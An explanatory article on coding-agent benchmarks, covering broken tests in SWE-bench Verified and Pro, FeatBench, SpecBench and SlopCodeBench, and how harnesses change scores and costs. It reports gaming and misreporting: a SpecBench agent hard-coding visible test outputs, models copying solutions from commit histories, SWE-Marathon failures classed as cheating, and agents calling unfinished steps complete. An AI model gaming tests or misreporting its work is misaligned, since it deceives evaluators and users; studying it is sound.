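OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark was that some of the answers were in models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. This makes the problem with the tests worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that nobody could pass from the description alone. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

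A later score is consistent with this. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) cites a score of 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, or 438 tasks. Only 418 tasks are outside the group OpenAI judged flawed, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the flawed ones, by guessing well or by remembering.

Tests can also be too weak to catch wrong patches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) sampled 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and, for 28.5% of them, constructed a wrong patch that passed the tests. Across 134 earlier submissions to the benchmark, models scored 14 points higher on the tasks with such a patch than on others of similar difficulty, which is consistent with some of the models' own wrong patches passing too.

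Rajan's 95% interval, 11.8 to 16.5 points, is narrow because it reflects only variation between models. The models all attempted the same 49 tasks, and only about 14 of those had weak tests. If average pass rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points (an assumed figure), the standard error for generalizing to other tasks is about 11 points. So although the weak tests are well documented, their effect on scores is much less certain.

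### Two audits of SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each one by running code and tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249, or 34.1%. Both counts could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

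OpenAI found four main kinds of flaw: tests that were too strict, descriptions that omitted requirements, tests that covered too little and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour. The two reviews differed most on tests that covered too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% has passed about 587 tasks, but at most 531 are sound, even by the lower count of broken tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests could account for about half of those, since the agent review put 30 tasks (4.1% of the benchmark) in that category. Memory or copying is a plausible explanation for the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that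 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, also audited SWE-bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve sampled 30 tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on them and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By this measure, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

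Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result. Random mistakes by its judge can't explain the result, because they would have produced many disagreements on DeepSWE too. But the judge could have been biased, for example if DeepSWE's task descriptions made it easier to predict what the tests would accept. The sample is small, and if a faulty test affects every run on its task, the 24% has a standard error of nearly 8 points. OpenAI's audit is stronger evidence because it went against OpenAI's own recommendation, although OpenAI also has a stake in how its models score.

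DeepSWE has had fewer outside checks. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's 113 tasks as original work with hand-written verifiers that check behaviour instead of a particular implementation. This should avoid the most common flaw in the SWE-bench family. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review, confirmed that the one task it checked was original. *DeepSWE v1.1*, a revised release, removes later commits from the agent's copy of the project and runs the tests in a fresh container.

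### How grading mistakes shrink the gap between models

Suppose a model really solves a share *s* of its tasks. Let *fn* be the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *fp* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. The reported pass rate is then

*s*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *s*)*fp*

With VentureBeat's figures, *fn* is 24% and *fp* is 8.5%. A model that really solves 50% of tasks would score 42.3%, and one that really solves 70% would score 55.8%. The 20-point gap shrinks to 13.5 points because these errors multiply any gap by 1 − *fn* − *fp*, which is 0.675 here. Detecting the smaller gap takes about 2.2 times as many runs.

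These error rates raise the scores of models that actually solve fewer than about 26% of tasks and lower the scores of models that solve more. At about 26%, the mistakes cancel out.

This calculation treats 24% as the share of correct solutions that the tests rejected and 8.5% as the share of wrong solutions that they accepted. VentureBeat's wording suggests that, but the percentages may be shares of all runs, in which case the grading was worse. If they are, and 60% of the solutions in the sample were correct, for example, the tests would have rejected about 40% of the correct solutions and accepted 21% of the wrong ones, and the 20-point gap would shrink to about 8 points.

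The formula also assumes that the same error rates apply to both models. With equal rates, the order of the models stays the same as long as *fn* and *fp* add up to less than 100%. Unequal rates can reverse the order. For example, if model A solves 60% of tasks but the tests reject 30% of its correct solutions, it scores 42%, while model B scores 47% if it solves 55% and the tests reject only 15%. Such a difference could arise if model B remembered the names that the tests expect. More runs can't correct this, because the error is in the grading.

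### When the reference solution fails

One basic check on a verifier is to run it on a solution known to be correct. The Centre for Software Excellence did this for FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 tasks in which an agent adds a feature to an existing Python project. The original developers' patches passed only 37.3% of the time on average. Many tests failed because of missing software, too little memory or conflicts between tests running at the same time. One project, which supplied about a third of the tasks, failed on every attempt.

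| Version of FeatBench | Tasks | Reference solutions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 156 | 37.3% |
| First repairs | 156 | 83.3% |
| Moved to the Harbor framework, with further repairs | 156 | 95.2% |
| Final version | 155 | 99.8% |

The first repairs raised GPT-5's score from 21.8% to 41.0%. A rough calculation suggests that the faulty environment explains the whole increase. Dividing each score by the reference solutions' pass rate gives 58% before the repairs and 49% after them, so there is no sign that GPT-5 itself did better the second time. (This assumes that the broken tasks were about as hard for GPT-5 as the others.)

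Even on SWE-bench Verified, the reference patches passed only 90.8% of tasks in the Centre's initial setup and 98.6% in a clean environment. The Centre also recommends running an agent that does nothing, similar to ExpertCrowd-SWE's check of the untouched code. The Centre now distributes its own version of FeatBench, but its reference runs are easy for others to repeat, unlike a judge's opinion of a patch.

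Running the reference solution can't expose every fault in the tests. In the pylint task, the original patch passes because it contains the function name that the tests require. Finding that kind of fault requires a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first.

### One wrong check among thousands

The last revision of FeatBench shows how much a few bad tests can lower the pass rate under a strict rule. The final version leaves out one task and about 0.2% of the test cases, and the pass rate rose from 95.2% to 99.8%. Removing one task can raise the rate by only about 0.6 points, so most of the rise presumably came from excluding those few tests.

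This problem grows with the number of checks. If one check in 1,000 is wrong and the errors are randomly distributed, a task with 12 checks has about a 1% chance of containing a wrong one. The chance is 54% for a task with 770 checks and 86% for one with 2,000. A perfect agent would therefore fail most of these larger tasks under a strict rule, but would still average 99.9% under a graded rule.

Graded scoring gives this protection only if the wrong check fails alone. In the pylint task, the import error stops the whole test file from loading, so a correct solution loses credit for every test in it.

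### What carries over to longer tasks?

The reference patches in METR's SWE-bench sample changed about 17 lines on average. Those in its earlier study changed over 500, which is still far less than a whole program. The formula for grading mistakes applies to tasks of any length, but the error rates need measuring again for each benchmark. Wrongful rejections are probably rarer in rebuilding tasks, where the original program supplies the expected outputs.

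We can't assume METR's 24-point gap applies to long tasks either. A larger change gives a reviewer more to object to, but someone who orders a new program may care less about house style than the maintainers of an established project. Benchmarks can also include such standards in the score, as FrontierCode does. The more direct evidence on long tasks comes from two benchmarks that test for problems an ordinary test suite could miss.

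### SpecBench: features that work only on their own

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 systems to build, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so only the hidden tests showed differences between models.

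The abstract reports that the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and explains that this is for the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. The slope for typical runs may be different. Code size is also a rough predictor of the gap, with an R² of 0.21. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks above 25,000 lines.

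Zhao and colleagues call this difference between visible and hidden test scores the reward hacking gap, but deliberate cheating was rare. In the clearest case, an agent asked to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run discarded that version because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests.

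More often, the agent wrote features that worked separately but didn't fit together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't use columns from a joined table. This database would disappoint a user nearly as much as a fake one, but the cause is poor design, which stricter rules against cheating wouldn't fix.

Part of the gap also comes from differences between the two sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues ran both on a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written earlier, under human supervision and without using SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have reported an error, such as one that called a function with too many arguments. The compiler's developers had tested it with a suite of more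 than 900 programs, all of them valid. A gap of 14.5 points can therefore arise without any attempt to game the visible tests, although the median gap for agents working on their own was 55 points.

Limited time may partly explain the trend with code size. Runs typically lasted two to four hours regardless of the system's size, which is little time to build a sound kernel. Some of the largest tasks also have few hidden tests. The database has 11, so each is worth about nine points.

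When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. It hardly changed for several other tasks. Better feedback seems to help an agent that hasn't noticed a problem it can solve.

SpecBench suggests a limit on what MirrorCode's hidden tests can reveal. They come from the same collection as the visible tests, so they may miss faults in kinds of use that the collection doesn't adequately cover.

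### SlopCodeBench: code quality after repeated extensions

Hidden tests can check whether features work together, but they don't measure how hard the code will be to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents extend their own programs through three to eight rounds of new requirements. Its 36 problems have 196 steps in all, and the agent never sees the tests. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files and later has to add support for other languages, so an early design that assumes Python makes the later steps harder.

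No agent completed every step of any problem. Orlanski and colleagues scored the steps under three rules. The strict rule requires every test to pass, including those from earlier steps. The isolated rule leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rule counts only tests of behaviour that the requirements state or show. Each model ran in its developer's harness or another standard one.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion |
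|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 |

Kimi K2.6 is one point (two steps) ahead of Opus 4.6 under the strict rule, but 16 points behind on core behaviour. Opus 4.6 more often got the main features right but failed on error handling, unstated edge cases or earlier features. Tests of these are also the most likely to depend on a debatable reading of the requirements. Since no agent has solved a whole problem, we can't rule out from the results alone that a few checks are wrong.

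Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity is in complicated functions. Each function's weight is its cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through it) times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. A program with one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, plus ten functions of complexity 5 and 16 lines each, has an erosion of 0.5. Orlanski and colleagues also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

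Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, the main function of Opus 4.7's program grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches. The agents' code averaged 0.68 for erosion, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python projects, and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.19.

The difference in verbosity is probably real, since only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. However, some of the patterns used to measure verbosity came from observed agent code and may fit it better than human code. The finding that erosion grew five times as fast in agents' code is weaker, because Orlanski and colleagues compare one step of the benchmark, which adds a whole feature, with one commit in a human project, which may change only a few lines.

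It is also unclear whether eroded code causes the failures in later steps. The share of steps with all core tests passing fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but later steps may be harder. A prompt experiment gives some evidence against a strong effect. Instructions to avoid verbose and overcomplicated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, yet its strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The drop amounts to only 11 steps and could be partly chance. Still, if erosion were the main obstacle, cutting it by more than half should have raised the solve rate. Eroded code may do harm only after many more changes, or when a person has to take over the program.

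## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness

A few lines of instructions more than halved the erosion in GPT-5.5's code on SlopCodeBench, and instructions are only one part of a harness. To measure how much the harness affects a score, researchers run the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses. These experiments need many runs, and a single multi-hour run can cost hundreds of dollars, so most of them use short tasks.

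### How a harness can change a long run

Every call to the model begins with the system prompt and the descriptions of the tools. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this text at about 800 tokens in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness, and 16,600 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Over 500 calls, that comes to 0.4 million tokens in mini-SWE-agent and 8.3 million in Claude Code. The prompt can also suit one way of working better than another. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex mostly serve developers who check on the agent as it works. When METR left GPT-5 to work alone in Codex, many runs ended with a short report to a user who didn't exist, offering to do things such as commit the changes to git. Both harnesses also encourage to-do lists for long tasks. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 didn't notice that its solution was poor until the last of its four planned steps, and submitted it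 anyway.

The tools determine what the model can see and do. Mini-SWE-agent offers only a command line, while Claude Code and the open-source harness OpenCode add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such components to mini-SWE-agent and tested the results on all 200 ProgramBench programs. The two most consistent improvements came from file tools and from subagents with a specific job, such as comparing the rebuilt program's behaviour with the original's. A subagent is a second copy of the model that starts with an empty history and reports back to the first. General-purpose subagents for design or coding could lower the score. All the components together raised it by 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The score here is presumably the average share of tests passed, since complete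 rebuilds are so rare.

Compaction has helped in some experiments and hurt in others. Hu and colleagues found it could hurt performance on ProgramBench. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, reports large gains from a package of changes that includes automatically shortening old tool outputs, but only when the model was restricted to a very small context window. Without the package, a run ended when the window was full. With a window of 262,144 tokens, runs with and without the package had similar results on SWE-bench Verified. Compaction probably helps when the run would otherwise end, and hurts when it hides details the model still needs.

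A harness can also have the work checked by something other than the agent that did it. Anthropic describes a harness for multi-hour coding that has a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator that checks it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) presents a similar loop, in which a manager chooses the next subtask, an executor with an empty history carries it out, and an auditor that can't change anything inspects the result. This loop raised Qwen 3.7-Plus's score from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, or from three to nine of 108 tasks. An independent check seems well suited to the failures in Multi-step SWE, where agents often described unfinished steps as complete.

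Retries matter more as runs get longer. If one call in 1,000 fails and the harness doesn't retry it, a run of 500 calls will break 39% of the time. METR had to add retries for timed-out requests before it could test Codex and Claude Code. Lewis's harness also detects commands that keep failing in the same way and prompts the model to try something else.

In the simplest harnesses, the run ends when the model submits. *StateM* (2026) describes a stricter rule, which divides the work into phases and lets the agent leave a phase only after meeting explicit conditions. It reports a score of 95.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A harness also needs a way to end runs in which the agent is stuck. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian research centre imec, one or two agents per experiment in the Pi harness produced repetitive gibberish until a four-hour limit ended the run.

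### Model effect, harness effect and interaction

One way to separate these influences is to write the score of a model in a harness as a sum:

score = average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

The model effect is how far a model's average over all harnesses lies above or below the overall average. The harness effect is the same for a harness, averaged over all models. The interaction is whatever remains. In this invented example, the order of the models depends on the harness:

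| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 44% | 42% |
| Average | 45% | 37% | 41% |

Model A's effect is −1 point and harness X's is +4, so adding both to the overall mean of 41% gives 44%. Model A actually scores 50% in harness X, so the interaction for that pair is +6 points. The interaction is also +6 for model B in harness Y, and −6 for the other two pairs.

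Model A leads by 10 points in harness X and trails by 14 in harness Y. Only the interaction between model and harness can cause this reversal, because the harness effect adds the same amount to both models' scores in any one harness. If every model uses a harness that raises all scores by 20 points, the absolute scores are hard to interpret but the ranking doesn't change.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) calculated these interactions for seven harnesses and ten models on 274 work tasks, some of them in software engineering. Kimi K3 averages 66.0 over all harnesses, Claude Code averages 65.9 over all models, and the overall average is 65.0. If the model and harness effects simply added, Kimi K3 in Claude Code would score about 67, but it scores 60. The largest mismatch is for Qwen3.8-27B in the Goose harness, which scores 24 points below expectation.

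These interactions reorder the middle of the ranking much more than the top. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first in six of the seven harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls from second in Codex to eighth in OpenClaw, although its score drops only about five points, from 69.5 to 64.3. Yao and colleagues ran each combination once per task. If we assume that the difference between two runs of a task has a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.8 points. On that assumption, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop in score is probably real, but many of the models it fell behind are too close together to rank reliably.

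### Is a new harness different from a second run?

Two runs with the same model and harness also produce different results, so a difference between harnesses means little unless we know how much results vary between identical runs. Liu and Han measured both by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on either 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks or only the hardest 45, and repeating some of the runs unchanged. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks each of four models passed, with each number coming from one full run.

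| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

Changing the harness altered the outcome of a median of 13% of these tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Changing the model altered 26%. No harness was consistently better across the seven models. On the larger set of easier tasks, which four models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For most individual models, the data can rule out only differences of more than five points.

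A few pairings of model and harness did behave differently. Qwen3.8-27B passed 8 to 9 points fewer of the larger set of tasks in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length, as Claude Code does. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended this way, and all but one failed. Raising the limit increased passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports the explanation without proving it (p = 0.076). With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks, but the two were less than two points apart on the easier ones, so a pairing that works well on some tasks may have no advantage on others.

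Without repeated runs, chance differences between harnesses can look like specialisation. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) compares five harnesses and four small models on 413 issues. With a Qwen model, two of the harnesses solved almost the same number of issues, but each solved dozens that the other missed. If an unchanged rerun altered 13% of outcomes here too, about 54 issues would change, roughly 27 from solved to unsolved and 27 from unsolved to solved. The two harnesses may therefore differ no more than two runs of the same harness would. Liu and Han tested this directly with two Qwen models. Among the hard tasks that only one of two harnesses solved in each round, the same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and a different one succeeded each time in seven.

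FrontierHarness Eval has the same problem on a smaller scale. Runta, a company that sells an environment for running agents, tested Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses, with 30 runs each. Codex came first with 20 passes (66.7%), and OpenCode and Hermes came last with 15 (50.0%). The 95% intervals are about 49% to 81% for Codex and 33% to 67% for OpenCode and Hermes.

Comparing results task by task would give the ranking weak support at best. Suppose the 30 runs were one attempt at each of 30 tasks, and Codex passed every task that OpenCode passed plus five more. That would be the strongest evidence for Codex that these totals allow, but an exact test would still give p = 0.06. The 17-point spread between the best and worst harnesses is also smaller than chance alone would typically produce. If all 12 harnesses were identical, each with a 58% pass rate, the best and worst would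 differ by about 29 points on average if all runs were independent, and by about 20 points if Kimi K3 were as consistent on each task as it was on CropChat. Codex may well be a better harness for Kimi K3 than some of the others, and it was ahead of Pi on CropChat too, but this experiment provides little evidence for its ranking of 12 configurations.

### Vendors' harnesses against METR's simple ones

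In February 2026, METR tested whether its time horizon estimates were too low because it uses its own general-purpose harnesses. One of them, ReAct, has the model take an action, look at the result and repeat. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals so that the harness can carry out the best one. METR already had results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and ran the same models in Claude Code and Codex.

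METR then repeatedly resampled the results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex had the longer horizon in 14.5%, which favours Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Raising the token limit barely changed the horizon for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. METR had allowed 8 million tokens for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5, and it repeated the Claude Code measurement with 32 million because the results hadn't clearly levelled off at the original limit. METR also looked for tasks on which the vendors' harnesses did unusually badly, and rescored correct answers that its own software had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. It still describes its connections to the two harnesses as rough, and thinks that prompts discouraging the models from giving up early might moderately improve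 the results.

METR concludes only that the choice of harness makes no huge difference for these two models. Time horizons are imprecise, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20% or 30%. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, METR compared each vendor's harness with the better of its own two simple harnesses for that model, and even which of those two is better depends on the model.

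The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a different result for the same model. GPT models consistently did better in Codex than in Terminus 2, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and up to 25% for GPT-5. The two comparisons used different tasks and different simple harnesses. Terminus 2 gives the model a bare command line, while Triframe gives it advice and a choice of actions at every step. GPT-5 may have needed some support of this kind, which either Codex or Triframe could provide. The smaller gap for GPT-5.4 would be consistent with newer models needing less of it.

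### Longer tasks: SWE-Marathon and ProgramBench

Results from short repairs may not carry over to long tasks. Hu and colleagues compared mini-SWE-agent with OpenCode, a more complex harness, on several benchmarks, using ten models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. On issue repair, OpenCode mainly helped weaker models. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard shows the same trend for another harness, OpenHands, which led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with a stronger model. On ProgramBench, however, only the stronger models benefited from OpenCode's extra features. A strong model may need little help with a bug fix but still benefit from better organisation when it has to build a whole program. The small effects that Liu and Han found for Opus 5.5 are therefore weak evidence of how much the harness would matter over ten hours.

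SWE-Marathon tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.6 on tasks of that length, each in both a vendor's own harness and Terminus 2. In all, Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, six with a vendor's own harness and seven with Terminus 2. They ran each combination five times on each of the 20 tasks, for 1,300 runs. No combination passed more than 30% of its runs.

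With 100 runs per combination, the experiment can detect only large harness effects on the pass rate. If two harnesses both have pass rates near 26%, the difference between them has a standard error of up to about 6 percentage points, even if the conclusion is limited to these 20 tasks. The effects on token use are much easier to detect.

| Model | Median tokens per run in Terminus 2 | Median tokens per run in the vendor's harness | Ratio |
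|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.40 million | 4.8 million (Codex) | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.4 million | 21.9 million (Claude Code) | 5 |

Opus 4.7 used 11 times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 but less than five times as many in the vendors' harnesses, so a comparison of the two models' efficiency also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5's low token count in Terminus 2 may not reflect efficient work. Desai and colleagues audited logs of failures there and classed more than half of them as attempts to cheat, which take fewer tokens than honest attempts.

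Runs that used more tokens did not pass more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use and then combined the tasks. The fifth of runs with the fewest tokens had a pass rate of 11.3%, and the fifth with the most had 8.3%. Some of the extra tokens went to repeated tool calls. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Not all of these repeats are waste, because rerunning a test after an edit also counts as a repeat.

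The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because GPT-5.5 had a context window of 400,000 tokens in Codex and a million in Terminus 2. This difference belongs in a comparison of the two products, since Codex users get the smaller window, but it makes the effect of the prompts and tools harder to isolate.

### Costs differ more than pass rates

On shorter tasks, too, token use can differ greatly between harnesses while success rates differ little. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but tokens per solved task varied by a factor of 40.

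imec ran Codex, Claude Code and Pi with two models on 64 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Each combination solved between 28 and 33 tasks, a spread that chance could easily produce. But with the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Codex finished all 64 in 1.26 hours, while the other two took 2.48 hours. On rented hardware, that meant $22.80 compared with $45. imec says that the cost per resolved task doubles from $0.35 to $0.70, but these appear to be costs per task attempted. Dividing by the tasks actually solved gives about $0.69 for Codex and $1.41 for the others, which is still a factor of two. Pi's figures leave out the runs in which an agent got stuck, so its real costs would be higher.

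Liu and Han trace the cost differences to how long the opening text is, how much history the harness keeps and how many steps the model takes. The lightest harness isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite its tiny prompt, because the model took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the history grew with every step. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. With Opus 5.5, the costs per run in all three harnesses were within 8% of each other.

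A software update can also change the cost without changing the model. Providers and self-hosted systems save work by storing the part of the input that stays the same from one call to the next. If something near the beginning changes each time, such as a date, nothing after it can be reused. imec found that one release of Claude Code reused 30% of its input, and 97% after a fix.

Failed runs can account for most of the cost, so averages over successful runs alone can be misleading. In FrontierHarness Eval, OpenCode was the cheapest harness per successful task, at $0.06, but it cost $3.24 per task when failed runs were included. Runta describes both figures as medians. This is hard to believe for Codex, whose figure rises from $0.12 to $3.47 even though two thirds of its runs succeeded, so the higher figures may be means or totals.

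### The measured effect depends on the scoring rule

The same change to a harness can look large under one scoring rule and negligible under another. Lewis compared two settings of one harness, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with context windows of about 20,000 to 49,000 tokens. In the improved setting, the harness shortened old tool outputs, responded to repeated failures and prevented some predictable command errors. Lewis scored both settings by the share of target tests that the patch fixed and by the number of tasks completely solved. Target tests are those that failed before the patch and should pass after it.

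| Benchmark | Tasks | Average share of target tests fixed | Tasks completely solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 28% → 49% | 43 → 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 15% → 33% | 31 → 72 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 11% → 20% | 2 → 3 |

On FeatureBench, the graded score nearly doubled, but the strict score rose by only one task. The tasks were so hard for this model that extra progress almost never resulted in a completed task, so a study that reported only the strict score would have found no effect. On SWE-bench Verified, where more tasks were within the model's ability, both scores improved clearly.

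These gains come from unusually tight conditions. Most current models have far larger context windows, and each Verified run lasted at most eight minutes. Lewis also built the harness and tuned it partly on the same families of benchmarks. A run of several hours can fill even a million-token window, so a similar problem may arise in longer tasks, but the same remedy is untested there.

Harness-Bench shows the opposite pattern. With the model GLM-5.3, OpenCode and Codex had average graded scores of 70.3 and 68.6, a gap that could be due to chance. But OpenCode's full-credit rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, so it must have scored lower than Codex, on average, on the tasks where it didn't earn full credit.

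In one Harness-Bench task, the agent had to collect documents from participants. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in the harness Hermes, downloaded a revised CV but overlooked a declaration that was still valid. It then recorded the declaration as missing and sent an unnecessary reminder. Its later checks found nothing wrong because the files matched the records. In Goose, the same model kept both documents. An omission like this lowers the score only slightly under partial credit but fails the whole task under a strict rule.

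Yao and colleagues also tested whether choosing a separate harness for each model improves scores. They chose the harnesses using one set of tasks and measured the results on others. Compared with using a single harness for all models, this raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points but changed the average graded score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction.

StateHarness raised the share of task chains completed from 29.4% to 35.3%. It also raised the share of individual cleanup checks passed from 87.0% to 95.4%, which cut failures on those checks by almost two thirds. The gain in completed chains looks much less secure, because the percentages match five and six chains out of 17, so the whole gain could be one chain.

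### One common harness or each vendor's own?

Benchmark developers who want to compare models can run every model in the same harness or run each model in the harness that its developer provides.

In the invented example, model A leads model B by 10 points when both use harness X and trails by 14 when both use harness Y. If A's vendor makes X and B's vendor makes Y, A's product leads by 6 points. That lead comes entirely from the better harness, since model B has a slightly higher average across the two harnesses. All three comparisons are accurate, but they measure different things.

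A common harness is the better choice for measuring models, because its general quality cancels out. It can still favour a model that happens to suit it, and it is most likely to disadvantage a model whose developer trained it to work with particular tools. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while models without this training varied far less. Results from the Center for AI Safety suggest that the disadvantage can be uneven. GPT models did worse in Terminus 2 than in Codex, but Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 scored 51.4% and 56.7% in Terminus 2, compared with 51.6% and 53.4% in Anthropic's own reports. A ranking based on Terminus 2 alone would therefore have underrated the GPT models relative to Claude, at least on that benchmark.

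Whether models use their vendors' harnesses or a shared one can change which model ranks first, though the margins are too small to mean much. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.5 was 0.3 points ahead of Claude 5 Fable when each used its vendor's harness, and 2.2 points behind when both used Terminus 2.

Testing each model in its vendor's harness is the better policy for someone choosing a product, because that is what customers get. But it favors companies that can afford to develop a good harness, and it doesn't settle how to test models that lack one. In SWE-Marathon, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 ran only in Terminus 2, so a table of each model's best result would give them one chance and four other models two. The policy can also put vendors at a disadvantage when their harness is designed to work with a user but the benchmark requires unattended work, as METR's GPT-5 runs suggest.

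Connecting a finished product to a benchmark introduces errors. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A low score in a vendor's harness may therefore be due more to how the tester set it up than to the vendor's work. Shared harnesses have this problem too, but one team can fix a fault for all models at once.

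The most informative design is to run each model in both its own harness and a common one, and to repeat at least some of the runs, as Liu and Han recommend for any comparison of harnesses. If a model leads in both, the choice of harness policy hardly matters. If it leads in only one, the cause is either an interaction between model and harness or noise, and the repeated runs help to tell which. Using both harnesses doubles the cost, a serious obstacle when a full set of runs costs tens of thousands of dollars, as it does for SWE-Marathon. A cheaper option is to use the common harness for every model and add the vendors' harnesses only for the few models whose ranking is in doubt.

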